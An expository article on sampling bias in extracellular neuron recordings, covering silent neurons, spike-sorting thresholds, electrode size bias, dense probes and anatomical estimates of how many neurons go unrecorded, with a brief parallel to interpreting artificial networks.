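# Silent and unrecorded neurons: sampling bias in electrode recordings and its lessons for interpreting artificial networks

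## What an electrode records and what "silent" means

Silent neurons are nerve cells that fire no electrical impulses, or almost none, while researchers observe them. Most of what neuroscientists know about single neurons in living brains comes from extracellular recording, in which an electrode sits in the tissue between cells and picks up impulses from those nearby. This method detects neurons only by their impulses, so a neuron that stays quiet does not appear in the data. If quiet neurons are common, the recorded neurons are a skewed sample, which biases estimates of how many neurons respond to a given sight or sound and how selectively they respond. Researchers who interpret artificial neural networks may make a similar error when they report the clearest neurons they find.

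The word "silent" is used loosely in this literature. Knowing how an impulse ends up in a data file makes the word's different meanings easier to see.

### From spike to unit

At rest, the inside of a neuron is electrically negative relative to the outside. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells* (Heredi, Olah and colleagues, 2025) reports an average resting voltage of −67.5 millivolts and a firing threshold of about −45 millivolts in cells from the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down. When the voltage crosses the threshold, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in, which drives the voltage up sharply. Potassium ions then flow out and bring it back down. This event, called an action potential or spike, takes about a millisecond and travels along the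 cell's output fibre, the axon, to other neurons. Spikes are all-or-none, so stronger input produces more of them, not larger ones. A neuron can receive a lot of input and still be silent if its voltage stays just below the threshold.

The ions that cross the membrane also change the voltage in the fluid outside, and an extracellular electrode measures this change. The signal is tiny and fades quickly with distance. *Discovering optimal features for neuron-type identification from extracellular recordings* (2024) used computer models of 105 cells. On average, a spike produced a swing of at least 20 microvolts out to about 35 micrometres from the cell, though this distance varied widely between cell types. Two of the model cells, both small types from the upper layers of the cortex, produced less than 20 microvolts even one micrometre from the cell body.

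Several neurons usually lie within range of one electrode tip, so the raw voltage is a mixture of their spikes. Spike sorting is the attempt to take the mixture apart. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, describe the usual procedure. Software first filters the signal, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 hertz, and then marks every moment at which the voltage passes a threshold, commonly three to five times the estimated noise. The noise estimate matters more than it might seem. A standard deviation taken over the whole signal grows when a nearby neuron fires a lot of large spikes, which raises the threshold and hides the smaller spikes of its neighbours. Many laboratories therefore use the median instead, which a few large spikes barely move:

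σ = median(|x|) / 0.6745,

where x is the filtered voltage and 0.6745 converts the median into a standard deviation for normally distributed noise.

The software then cuts out two or three milliseconds around each crossing, reduces each waveform to a few numbers that describe its shape, and groups similar waveforms into clusters. Spikes from one neuron tend to look alike because their shape depends on the cell's form and its position relative to the electrode. If a cluster looks clean enough, the experimenter attributes its spikes to one neuron and calls it a unit. One check on this attribution uses the refractory period, the two or three milliseconds after a spike in which a neuron cannot fire again. A cluster with many shorter gaps between spikes must contain spikes from more than one cell. A cluster without such gaps may still combine two slow neurons that never fired close together. Small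 spikes that the software cannot separate go into a shared "multiunit" cluster.

Sorting algorithms also need tens of spikes from a cell before they can form a cluster for it, according to *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* (2018). Rey and colleagues describe a test in which three expert operators sorted simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons, where the correct answer was known. The operators did almost perfectly with up to four neurons, but they recovered at most about eight to ten, however many the simulation contained. They most often missed the neurons that fired least.

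Two other methods can find a neuron without waiting for it to fire. One is cell-attached recording, in which the experimenter presses a glass pipette against a single cell and can tell from the electrical seal that a cell is there. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka et al., 2008) points out that a neuron with a very low firing rate is then as likely to be sampled as one that fires often. However, the method records only one cell at a time.

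Calcium imaging uses a microscope and a fluorescent indicator that brightens when calcium enters a firing cell. Heredi and colleagues could watch about a thousand cells at once this way. Current indicators do not resolve single spikes (Levenstein and Okun, 2022, *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*), so a cell that never brightens may still have fired now and then.

### Four kinds of missing neuron

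A report that most neurons in some region were "silent" can mix four different situations:

- The neuron never fired during the session.
- The neuron fired, but too rarely for spike sorting to isolate it.
- The neuron fired, but its rate did not change reliably with any stimulus in the experiment. It is unresponsive, and it does appear as a unit. It goes missing only if the experimenters leave unresponsive units out of their results.
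- The neuron fired and responded, but it was too far from the electrode, its signal was too small, or the sorting merged it with another unit.

A neuron that doesn't fire during a recording isn't necessarily dead or damaged. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* (2016) reports that 163 of 190 cell-attached recordings from one layer of the rat hippocampus came from silent neurons, and that such cells readily fired when injected with current.

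The line between never firing and firing too rarely is partly a convention. Levenstein and Okun call a neuron silent if it fires fewer than 0.01 spikes per second, which allows it up to 17 spikes in half an hour. Extracellular studies often use a much higher cut-off. *Ketamine evoked disruption of entorhinal and hippocampal spatial maps* (2023) discarded every cluster with fewer than 100 spikes. In a half-hour session, that would remove any neuron firing below about 0.06 spikes per second, including one firing at 0.03, which Levenstein and Okun would not call silent.

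An invented example shows how the four cases differ. Twelve neurons surround an electrode in a rat's auditory cortex. Over thirty minutes, the experimenter plays each of five sounds, A to E, many times and keeps only units with at least 100 spikes.

| Neuron | Spikes in 30 minutes | Sounds that drive it | In the sorted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | A, C | Unit 1 |
| 2 | 600 | B | Unit 2, merged with neuron 11 |
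| 3 | 450 | A, D | Unit 3 |
| 4 | 240 | E | Unit 4 |
| 5 | 3,600 | none | Unit 5 |
| 6 | 1,800 | none | Unit 6 |
| 7 | 40 | D | Absent, too few spikes |
| 8 | 12 | none | Absent, too few spikes |
| 9 | 0 | none | Absent |
| 10 | 0 | none | Absent |
| 11 | 500 | C | Unit 2, merged with neuron 2 |
| 12 | 700 | E | Absent, too far away |

Only neurons 9 and 10 never fired, but an experimenter who ends up with six units for twelve neurons might conclude that half the cells were silent. Neuron 8 also counts as silent under the 0.01 convention, while neuron 7 does not. Neurons 11 and 12 fire often and are responsive, so it would be wrong to call them silent. The merger has also distorted unit 2, which seems to respond to both B and C although neither of its neurons does. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* (2025) warns that a merged unit has the summed firing rate of its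 members, and that their separate preferences can average away.

Now suppose the experimenter adds a sixth sound, the call of a rat pup, and plays it 40 times within the same half hour. Neuron 9 fires three spikes at each call, for a total of 120, so the previously silent cell now counts as a unit, and a very selective one. Neuron 6 doubles its firing rate during the call, so it no longer counts as unresponsive. If the experimenter had played the call only ten times, neuron 9 would have fired 30 spikes and still been missing, this time because it fired too rarely.

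Session length has a similar effect. If the original five-sound session runs for ninety minutes at the same pace, neuron 7 reaches 120 spikes and counts as a unit. If it runs for ten minutes, neuron 4 drops to 80 spikes and no longer counts. Neither change helps detect neurons 11 and 12, which require better sorting and a closer electrode.

Real neurons can also change from silent to active. Rich, Liaw and Lee (2014), in *Large environments reveal the statistical structure governing hippocampal representations*, studied place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is at particular spots, called the cell's place fields. On the short tracks and small arenas of most experiments, only 20 to 50 percent of the cells in the relevant part of the rat hippocampus have a place field. Rich and colleagues put five rats on an unfamiliar track and lengthened it in stages from 3 to 48 metres.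 Extracellular electrodes detect only cells that fire, so to count the cells that were silent on the track, they analysed only the 253 neurons whose spikes they could isolate while the rats slept before and after the run. As the track grew, some cells that had been silent on the early stretches fired on later ones, and by 48 metres about 65 percent had at least one field. Some of the remaining 35 percent formed fields when the rats later explored a second environment.

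### Local, sparse and dense codes

The number of silent neurons bears on how the brain represents things. In *Sparse coding*, Földiák and Endres (2008) sort neural codes by the average fraction of neurons that are strongly active at any one time. In a local code, each item has its own neuron or small group of neurons, as each letter on a keyboard has its own key. In a dense code, about half of all neurons are active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it, as in the binary codes that computers use for characters. In a sparse code, which lies between the two, each item activates a different small subset of the neurons.

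Twelve neurons that are either on or off can represent 12 items in a local code (one neuron per item), 66 in a sparse code with exactly two neurons active at a time, and 4,096 in a dense code that uses every pattern. But dense codes are hard to read out, as Olshausen notes in *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, whereas sparse and local codes are easy. Földiák (2002) stresses in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, however, that because no two items in a local code share a neuron, nothing an animal learns about one item carries over to a similar one.

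Földiák concluded that the cortex uses sparse codes but left open how sparse they are. Missing neurons affect the estimate because it is the fraction of counted neurons that respond. In the invented example, each of the five sounds drives 1.8 of the twelve neurons on average, or 15 percent. An experimenter who counts only the six sorted units gets 23 percent. One who also drops the two unresponsive units gets 35 percent, and would describe the same patch of cortex as using a fairly dense code. Claims of a local code are also uncertain, because a neuron that responds to one of the five sounds may respond to hundreds of others that the experimenter didn't play.

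A sparse code predicts that many neurons will respond to nothing in a short experiment, but that hardly any will never respond at all. If each sound drives 15 percent of the neurons, then the average neuron responds to 15 percent of the sounds. Suppose that all neurons are equally likely to respond and that their responses to different sounds are independent. The chance that a given neuron responds to none of K sounds is then 0.85 to the power K. For five sounds this is 44 percent, close to the five neurons in twelve that respond to nothing in the table above. For twenty sounds it is 4 percent, and for fifty it is well under a tenth of a percent.

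Ovsepian (2019), in *The dark matter of the brain*, holds that most neurons are permanently silent. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic objects in *Silent Neurons* that experiments use a narrow set of stimuli. Nobody has played a rat every sound it could hear, for example. Neuroskeptic therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a cell is permanently silent.

That seems right, though the assumption that all neurons are equally likely to respond is too simple. Rich and colleagues tested the equivalent assumption for place cells, and it fit the data poorly. The distribution that did fit had an average of about 3.5 fields per cell. If every cell had formed fields at that rate, about 3 percent would have had none on the full track, but the actual figure was 35 percent. A few cells had many fields and a large group had few or none. Heredi and colleagues found something similar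 over time. About half the cells in their mice showed no activity in a given half-hour session, and a silent cell had a 54 percent chance of becoming active in the next. If those chances were independent, about 2 percent of the first day's silent cells would have stayed silent through all six days, but more than that did. So some neurons are persistently less likely to fire than others, which a simple sparse code doesn't predict, though they are far from permanently silent.

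Silent neurons can exist without sparse coding, although Neuroskeptic also writes that their existence implies it. Suppose that ten of the twelve neurons never fire and the other two respond to every sound. Only 17 percent of the neurons are active at any time, close to the figure in the example, but the same two are active each time, and their activity carries no information about which sound was played. To distinguish this arrangement from a sparse code, an experimenter has to follow the same neurons across many stimuli, including neurons that have not fired yet.

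## How electrodes and experimenters select neurons

A neuron appears in an experiment's data only if it passes several filters. Some are physical, some are in the software, and some are habits of the experimenter. The table lists them in the order they apply.

| Filter | Neurons it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance and spike amplitude | Cells whose spikes have faded into the noise by the time they reach the electrode |
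| Cell and axon size | Small cells, which often have thin, slow axons |
| Searching for spikes while advancing the electrode | Cells that are quiet as the electrode passes, or hard to keep hold of |
| Search stimuli | Cells that don't respond to whatever the experimenter uses to find cells |
| Minimum number of spikes | Cells that fire rarely during the session |
| Merging of units | Quiet cells whose spikes look like a busier neighbour's |
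| Quality thresholds | Units that the sorter did isolate, but with small or infrequent spikes |

Missing some kinds of neuron more than others biases the sample, which is much worse than shrinking it at random. *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model* (2025) separates the two effects with a simulation of a patch of cortex, where the true spike times of every cell are known. Modern spike-sorting programs isolated only about 10 percent of the neurons within 50 micrometres of the simulated probe. The small size of the sample made no difference to how well its activity distinguished between stimuli. But a neuron's chance of being isolated depended on its firing rate, the spatial extent of its spikes, its layer in the cortex and the type of synapse it makes. These biases cut the ability to distinguish stimuli by nearly half.

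### Distance and size

Distance is the most nearly random filter, since a neuron 200 micrometres from the electrode is usually out of range whatever it responds to. But the range depends on the cell, because larger cells tend to produce larger spikes, which an electrode can detect from farther away. Towe and Harding described this bias in *Extracellular microelectrode sampling bias* (1970), and researchers still quote their summary: "the larger the fish, the higher the probability of a hit".

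Electrodes can oversample large cells because they detect them from farther away. Suppose an electrode can detect a large cell from 80 micrometres away and a small one from 40. As the electrode moves down through the tissue, it detects every large cell inside a cylinder with a radius of 80 micrometres, and every small cell inside a cylinder half as wide. The wider cylinder has four times the volume, so a large cell is four times as likely to be sampled. If the electrode stays in one place, the detection regions are spheres instead, and a large cell is eight times as likely to be sampled.

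Recordings from the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, are consistent with this size bias. In monkeys, this nucleus contains about eight small "parvocellular" neurons for every large "magnocellular" one. Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024), in *More than expected*, found a ratio of only about 1.5 to 1 among their units with narrow spikes, and they suggest size bias as a reason. If so, magnocellular neurons were about five times as likely to be recorded as parvocellular ones. Their spikes were no larger on average than those of the other cells, but Sun and colleagues did not adjust the electrode's position for each cell. An electrode left in place picks up large cells from farther away, so their spikes have already shrunk by the time they reach it.

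If experimenters know how much more likely they are to detect large cells, they can correct for it. Humphrey, Corrie and Rietz (1978), in *Properties of the pyramidal tract neuron system*, did this for pyramidal tract neurons in the monkey's motor cortex. These neurons send their axons down through a bundle of fibres called the pyramidal tract, and many of the axons continue into the spinal cord. To identify the neurons, an experimenter gives the tract an electric shock, which sends antidromic (backward-travelling) spikes along the axons to the cell bodies in the cortex. The delay before the spike arrives shows how fast the axon conducts, and thicker axons conduct faster.

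Humphrey and colleagues recorded 1,375 cells that they had identified this way. A neuron's chance of being detected depends on its size and on how far its electric field extends, so they used a mathematical model to correct for these differences. They estimated that about 85 percent of the pyramidal tract neurons in the area conduct slowly. The uncorrected sample also suggested that most of them do.

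As a hypothetical example of such a correction, suppose a sample contains 59 slow cells and 41 fast ones, and fast cells are four times as likely to be detected. Counting each slow cell four times gives 236 slow cells to 41 fast ones, so an estimated 85 percent of the cells are slow. This result is only as good as the estimate of the detection probabilities. The correction also can't account for a type of cell that has no chance of detection, because the sample contains none to multiply.

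### Why slow cells are still rarely recorded

Forty years later, slow pyramidal tract neurons were still scarce in published recordings. In *Slowly-Conducting Pyramidal Tract Neurons in Macaque and Rat*, Kraskov, Soteropoulos and colleagues (2019) report that only 7 percent of the pyramidal tract neurons their group had previously recorded with metal electrodes in awake macaques had antidromic delays longer than 4 milliseconds. Over the roughly 47 millimetres from the tract to the motor cortex, a 4-millisecond delay corresponds to a conduction speed of about 12 metres per second.

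Cell size was one possible reason. The shocks might also have failed to excite the thinnest axons. Or spikes from the fast axons, which reach the cortex first, might have set off inhibition that kept the slow cells from firing when their own antidromic spikes arrived.

To decide between these explanations, Kraskov and colleagues used a probe with 32 contacts in an area 290 micrometres high and 51 wide. They deliberately ignored fast cells and looked for slow ones, finding 67 in three anaesthetised macaques. The slow cells' spikes had median amplitudes between 100 and 200 microvolts, compared with 200 to over 600 for the fastest cells. A typical slow cell showed up on only five to nine contacts, while the fastest cells showed up on all 32. The true difference in amplitude is probably larger, because the experimenters had moved the probe to get the best signal from the slow cells but not from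 the fast ones.

The other two explanations had little support. About half of the slow cells responded to shocks below 300 microamps, well under the 750 that the experimenters used for searching, and raising the strength to 2,000 added only four cells. To test for inhibition, they gave a second shock 10 milliseconds after the first, when any inhibition should have built up. All 57 slow cells tested this way responded to the second shock, but a cell that inhibition silenced completely would never have been among the 57. A second test avoided this problem by injecting bicuculline, a drug that blocks inhibition, next to the probe in two of the animals. The drug caused seizures, so it was clearly working, but no new slow cells appeared.

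Kraskov and colleagues conclude that the shortage of slow cells is mainly due to recording bias, including bias from their own habits. Fast cells give larger and steadier signals, so experimenters tend not to pursue slow ones, especially when an awake animal has to complete many trials before the cell is lost. Kraskov and colleagues doubt they would have collected as many slow cells if they had not decided to ignore the fast ones from the start.

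The figures of 7 and 85 percent aren't directly comparable. Kraskov and colleagues call a cell slow if it conducts at about 10 metres per second or less, and they count Humphrey and Corrie's recordings among those dominated by fast cells. Humphrey and Corrie therefore probably set their 1978 dividing line at a higher speed.

Even the 2019 sample may leave out a large part of the population. Its slowest macaque cell conducted at 6.6 metres per second. By the usual rule of 6 metres per second for each micrometre of axon diameter, that cell's axon would be about 1.1 micrometres thick. Anatomists put the median diameter of axons from this area at about 1.09 micrometres, so about half could be thinner than any in the sample. But the rule may not hold for thin axons. If the factor for these axons is 12 to 15 rather than 6, even very thin ones would conduct at about the speeds Kraskov and colleagues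 observed, and the sample would miss few cells.

Most of what neuroscientists know about the pyramidal tract comes from its fast-conducting cells. *Axon diameters and conduction velocities in the macaque pyramidal tract* (2014) describes the function of the slowest fibres, which are numerous, as an enigma.

### Searching for cells

In a traditional recording, the experimenter lowers a single electrode slowly through the tissue while watching the signal and listening to it on a loudspeaker, and stops when a neuron with clear spikes comes into range. This method can easily miss quiet neurons. Kraskov and colleagues advanced their probe by 2 micrometres every 1.5 seconds. At that speed, an electrode spends less than a minute within 35 micrometres of any given cell. A neuron that fires 0.01 spikes per second will more often than not produce no spike in that time, and a single spike is unlikely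 to make the experimenter stop. To detect even quiet cells, Kraskov and colleagues delivered shocks to the pyramidal tract in time with the probe's steps.

Most experimenters who want to make cells fire during the search use a stimulus instead, such as a moving bar or a sound. This finds some quiet cells, but only those that respond to the stimulus. Studies of human patients similarly use a screening session to choose the pictures for the main experiment. Sun and colleagues cite Talebi and Baker's (2016) suggestion that positioning a single electrode by hand while playing a search stimulus favours the neurons the experimenter prefers.

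Some evidence for this comes from the face patches, areas of the monkey's visual cortex where many neurons respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports a lower percentage of face-selective cells with multichannel probes than earlier studies found with single tungsten electrodes. According to the paper, this is probably because the probes pick up many nearby neurons, including smaller ones. Size bias may therefore account for part of the difference, and the comparison can't show how much comes from the experimenter's choices.

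Sun and colleagues tried to survey the thalamus with as little selection as possible. They recorded from three awake monkeys watching coloured visual noise, mostly with multichannel electrodes that they did not position for any particular cell. They sorted the 303 units into seven classes by the shape of their spikes. Four classes, totalling 174 units, had the textbook shape of a sharp dip in voltage followed by a smaller rise. Another 38 units were in a class that typically had an extra rise before the dip. The remaining 91 units, or 30 percent, had mainly upward spikes.

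Single-channel electrodes had missed nearly all of this variety: 46 of the 48 units that Sun and colleagues recorded with them had downward spikes. One possible reason is that experimenters with a single channel look for strong signals. Another is that detection software often marks a spike only when the voltage falls below a negative threshold, so it can miss spikes that mainly go up. Sun and colleagues often used a negative threshold while searching, and they warn that the true share of upward spikes may be higher than 30 percent.

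However, the missing units may come from retinal axons rather than thalamic neurons. Upward spikes are typical of recordings from axons, and these units responded to the stimulus sooner than those with downward spikes, as one would expect of input from the retina. If they are retinal axons, their cell bodies are in the eye, and counting them as thalamic cells would create a new error.

In the same recordings, Sun and colleagues tried to map each unit's receptive field, the part of the visual scene that drives it, and failed for 75 of the 303 units. The failure rate depended heavily on the stimulus. It was 9 percent with a coarse noise pattern and 30 percent with a fine one. About two-thirds of the units without a mapped field still changed their firing rate when the noise appeared, so not all of them were unresponsive.

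The overall figure of 25 percent is probably too low because of how Sun and colleagues filtered units. To be sure that a unit was inside the right part of the thalamus, they kept units without a receptive field only if another unit on the same channel had one. This excluded all units on any channel where none had a mappable field.

One of their results goes against the idea that searching favours responsive cells. If it did, recordings with single-channel electrodes should have included fewer units without a receptive field, but they included more, 44 percent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the electrodes, which were sharper and had a higher electrical resistance. With only 48 units and such different equipment, the comparison is weak evidence about search habits either way.

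### Losses during sorting and analysis

After a recording, spike sorting requires a minimum number of spikes, so it removes neurons that fired rarely, which are often the selective ones. Suppose an experimenter shows 50 pictures ten times each. One neuron fires five spikes each time a particular picture appears and is otherwise silent, so it produces 50 spikes. Another responds the same way to ten of the pictures and produces 500. With a cut-off of 100 spikes, only the less selective neuron remains.

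Merging also tends to hide quiet neurons. If a neuron that fires 2 spikes per second shares a unit with one that fires 20, it contributes only one spike in eleven, and its responses are hard to see. *Efficient and reliable spike sorting from neural recordings* gives an example from the premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements. The animals had to compare the lengths of two stimuli separated by a two-second gap, which meant remembering the first length during the gap. One neuron fired rarely, but early in the gap its firing depended on that length. A sorter that used principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising waveforms, merged this neuron with another, and much of the information about the first length was lost. UMAP, a nonlinear method, kept the two neurons apart.

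Finally, experimenters apply quality thresholds to the units the sorter has isolated. Dąbrowska, Voges and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Resting State Spiking Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex*, recorded from two resting monkeys with an array of 100 electrodes. They kept only units with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 2.5 and an average rate of at least one spike per second. That minimum rate is a hundred times Levenstein and Okun's cut-off for silence, and a neuron must fire about 900 spikes in a fifteen-minute session to reach it.

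Dąbrowska and colleagues set these thresholds because they wanted to measure how pairs of neurons vary together, which takes many clean spikes. But they also offer their data as a reference for computer models of the resting cortex. A modeller who matched every simulated neuron to these firing rates would build a network with no quiet cells. The signal-to-noise threshold also repeats the electrode's bias, because the small and distant cells that made it through sorting are the most likely to fail it.

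### What dense probes change

Many laboratories now record with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon shafts with hundreds or thousands of contacts. The version for monkeys has 4,416 contacts along a 45-millimetre probe, and experimenters can record from any 384 of them at a time. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) points out that this separates choosing recording sites from positioning the probe. Experimenters can insert the probe, survey activity along its length and then select contacts in software. They still choose the brain region and the stimuli, but they no longer have to pick cells one by one, so they have a better chance of recording small or unresponsive neurons alongside large, responsive ones.

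Packing the contacts more tightly also relaxes the filters for amplitude and size. Ye, Shelton and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, describe a probe whose contacts are 6 micrometres apart, compared with about 25 in the first Neuropixels design. They used recordings from the mouse visual cortex to compute what a sparser probe would have picked up in the same place, which avoids the large differences between sessions. The dense probe yielded more than twice as many visually responsive neurons as the simulated first-generation layout, and 1.7 times as many after strict quality checks. However, at full density its 384 active channels span only 288 micrometres of tissue, instead of 3,840.

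These yields include only neurons that responded reliably to the pictures. The sorter isolated an average of 147 neurons per recording, of which 44 responded reliably. So the bias toward responsive cells can return during analysis, even after the experimenter has stopped searching for them. But the other hundred or so neurons are still in the data for others to study.

The extra neurons seem much like the ones sparser probes record. Ye and colleagues tested how well they could tell from the neurons' activity which picture a mouse was seeing. They were slightly more accurate with the dense probe, but the advantage disappeared when they compared equal numbers of neurons. This suggests that the amplitude filter does little harm to this measurement. The result is compatible with the simulation in which biased sorting cut discrimination by nearly half, because that simulation compared the sorted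 neurons with the whole population, while Ye and colleagues could compare only neurons that had already passed through a sorter and a test of visual responsiveness.

Dense probes also pick up more signals that don't come from cell bodies. Some of the spikes that Ye and colleagues recorded faded within 20 micrometres, so a sparser probe could miss them between two contacts. To find their source, the team applied muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies in the area but leaves axons arriving from elsewhere active. Of 175 units, 23 kept firing, and all 23 had this small extent. Axons are therefore a likely source of many of the newly visible units, as with the upward spikes in the thalamus.

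In most of the mouse brain regions they sampled, more than 10 percent of units had spikes this small in extent. In the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus full of tiny granule cells, the figure was 75 percent. Ye and colleagues are cautious about concluding that dense probes can now record these cells, because granule cells fire little and their spikes are usually broader than the ones in these recordings. Some of the units may be granule cells, and others may be axons or a different type of neuron.

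Recordings made with better hardware still need sorting. *Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode* (2026) notes that the average number of neurons per contact remains fairly low even on modern probes. The simulation in which sorters isolated about a tenth of the nearby neurons included a virtual Neuropixels probe, so having many contacts does not guarantee a complete or unbiased sample.

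More contacts do nothing for a neuron that doesn't fire. The chance that a neuron ends up in the data is roughly a product:

P(in the data) = P(in range) × P(fires enough) × P(isolated by the sorter) × P(kept in the analysis),

where each factor assumes that the neuron has passed the ones before it. A dense probe raises the chance that a neuron is in range and that the sorter can isolate it. It has no effect on how often the neuron fires. If a cell fires 18 spikes in a session, 384 channels give the sorter more views of those spikes, which helps to separate them from a neighbour's but does not add a nineteenth. For a cell that never fires, the second factor is zero, and so is the product.

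An extracellular electrode can find such a cell only if the experimenter makes the cell fire, as the shocks to the pyramidal tract do. Kraskov and colleagues note that some slow cells may respond to the shock but never fire on their own or during a task, as other researchers have documented for macaque neurons that connect the two halves of the brain. But the method works only for neurons whose axons the experimenter can reach with a second electrode, which excludes the many cells whose axons stay within the cortex.

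## Counting the neurons that should have been recorded

An electrode can't detect a silent neuron, but researchers can estimate how many neurons it misses by comparing the units in a recording with the number of neurons in the surrounding tissue. The argument runs as follows:

1. An electrode can pick out the spikes of any neuron within a certain distance.
2. Anatomy gives the number of neurons within that distance.
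3. Recordings yield far fewer units.
4. So most of the neurons near the electrode are silent.

The conclusion follows only if the sorter identifies nearly every nearby neuron that fires as a separate unit. A sorter that merges neurons would produce the same shortage even if every cell were active. So would an electrode with a shorter reach than researchers assume, or one that kills the cells around it.

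### The count in the hippocampus

Henze, Borhegyi and colleagues (2000) made the best-known version of this comparison in *Intracellular features predicted by extracellular recordings in the hippocampus in vivo*. They recorded from anaesthetised rats with a tetrode, a bundle of four fine wires whose tips pick up the same spikes at slightly different strengths, while also recording from inside a single nearby neuron. The electrode inside the neuron registered every spike it fired, so they knew which of the tetrode's signals came from that neuron and how large its spikes were when recorded from outside.

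According to Rey and colleagues, these paired recordings showed that spikes from a single neuron can be distinguished up to about 50 micrometres from the cell body. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012), in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, put the outer limit for detecting spikes at about 140 micrometres. Between the two distances, a neuron's spikes stand out from the noise but are too small to attribute to one cell.

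The expected number of neurons is their density times the volume within reach. Pedreira and colleagues take a density of 300,000 neurons per cubic millimetre from Henze's paper. In this part of the hippocampus, however, the cell bodies lie in a thin sheet, so most of a 140-micrometre sphere contains none. If the electrode sits in the middle of a sheet of thickness h, and its reach r is more than half of h, the expected number is

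N = ρ × π × (r²h − h³/12),

where ρ is the density. For a sheet 50 micrometres thick, this gives about 108 neurons within 50 micrometres and 914 within 140.

Henze and colleagues' own estimates are similar. They calculated that about 1,000 neurons lie within electrical reach of a tetrode, and that 60 to 100 of these should produce spikes large enough to separate. Tetrodes usually yielded about six units. Most of the 1,000 neurons are too far away to be expected to yield a unit, so the six should be compared with the 60 to 100, of which they make up 6 to 10 percent. Henze and colleagues concluded that a large percentage of the pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of this region, are silent in any given behavioural condition. Their conclusion leaves open whether the same cells fire in a different one.

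Shoham, O'Connor and Segev (2006), in *How silent is the brain*, extended the argument to the brain in general. They reviewed evidence from several recording methods that many areas are far less active than neuroscientists commonly think, and they named the missing cells "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter in astronomy. The term includes silent neurons as well as cells that fire rarely or only to very specific stimuli. Pedreira and colleagues cite this review for a wider version of the gap, with a few hundred neurons per electrode expected from anatomy and at most six found in experiments.

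### A smaller gap in the visual cortex

A more recent count gave a quite different result. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared electrode recordings with calcium imaging at the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. They made the same kind of calculation for Neuropixels probes in the visual cortex of mice to estimate how many neurons the electrodes missed. They assumed that each probe could record from a half-cylinder of tissue with a radius of 50 micrometres. The probes detected an average of 116 units with the broad spikes typical of excitatory neurons, which implies a density of 42,000 excitatory neurons per cubic millimetre. The anatomical figure is about 90,000.

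By these numbers, the half-cylinder should have contained about 250 excitatory neurons, so the probes found nearly half of them, compared with less than a tenth for the tetrode in the hippocampus.

Several differences between the experiments could explain this. The hippocampal sheet is more than three times as dense, so a tetrode there has to distinguish more cells, with four contacts instead of 383. The Allen sessions also lasted three hours, during which the mice watched moving gratings, photographs and film clips. A neuron that fires 0.01 spikes per second produces 108 spikes in three hours but only 18 in half an hour. The probes may also have made the cells more active. Siegle and colleagues mention an imaging study that found raised calcium around a newly inserted silicon probe for at least 30 minutes. Finally, hippocampal neurons may really be quieter than those in the visual cortex.

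The estimate also depends on which units are counted. The 116 units are all those the sorter produced before quality checks. Siegle and colleagues then dropped units that were absent for more than a tenth of the session, that seemed to be missing more than a tenth of their spikes, or that had too many spikes within the refractory period. After these checks, each visual area yielded about 46 units in ordinary mice and 56 in mice that carried a calcium indicator. If those figures apply to the same half-cylinder, the probes found only about a fifth of the neurons.

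Neither figure is an exact count of neurons. Some of the 116 units are mixtures of several cells, and some may be axons from elsewhere. The checks must also have removed some real neurons that fired in only part of the session.

The anatomical figure is also somewhat uncertain. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, a 2025 review, gives about 92,000 neurons of all types per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. If a fifth of those are inhibitory, the excitatory density is about 74,000, and the probes' share rises from 47 to 57 percent. The visual cortex may be denser than average, but even an error of this size could not account for the hippocampal gap.

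### How far an electrode reaches

The assumed reach has a much larger effect. The table shows how the results change with it, using the hippocampal sheet described above and the Allen count before quality checks.

| Assumed reach | Neurons expected near the tetrode | Share found by the tetrode | Share found in the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 micrometres | 48 | 13% | 95% |
| 50 micrometres | 108 | 6% | 47% |
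| 100 micrometres | 461 | 1% | 12% |

A reach of 35 micrometres is quite possible, because spikes in the computer models of 105 cells had shrunk to 20 microvolts at that distance, on average. Ye and colleagues measured noise of about 10.5 microvolts with first-generation Neuropixels probes in mouse brains. A detection threshold of three to five times that noise would be 31 to 53 microvolts, too high to detect a 20-microvolt spike, although some sorters can find spikes below the threshold by combining many contacts. Other evidence suggests a longer reach. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* cites reports of units more than 100 micrometres from the electrode, and Henze and colleagues' figure of 50 micrometres comes from real neurons, not models.

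An overestimated reach could therefore explain almost the whole gap in the visual cortex, which disappears if the reach is about 34 micrometres. In the hippocampus, it can explain only part of the gap. Shortening the reach from 50 to 35 micrometres removes 60 of the roughly 100 missing neurons, but seven in eight of the cells still within range don't appear as units. Six units would be a complete count only if the reach were about 17 micrometres, which the paired recordings rule out.

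### Damage from the probe

Pushing an electrode into the brain can kill neurons or move them out of range. A dead neuron is missing from the recording but still part of the anatomical count, because anatomists usually count cells in intact tissue.

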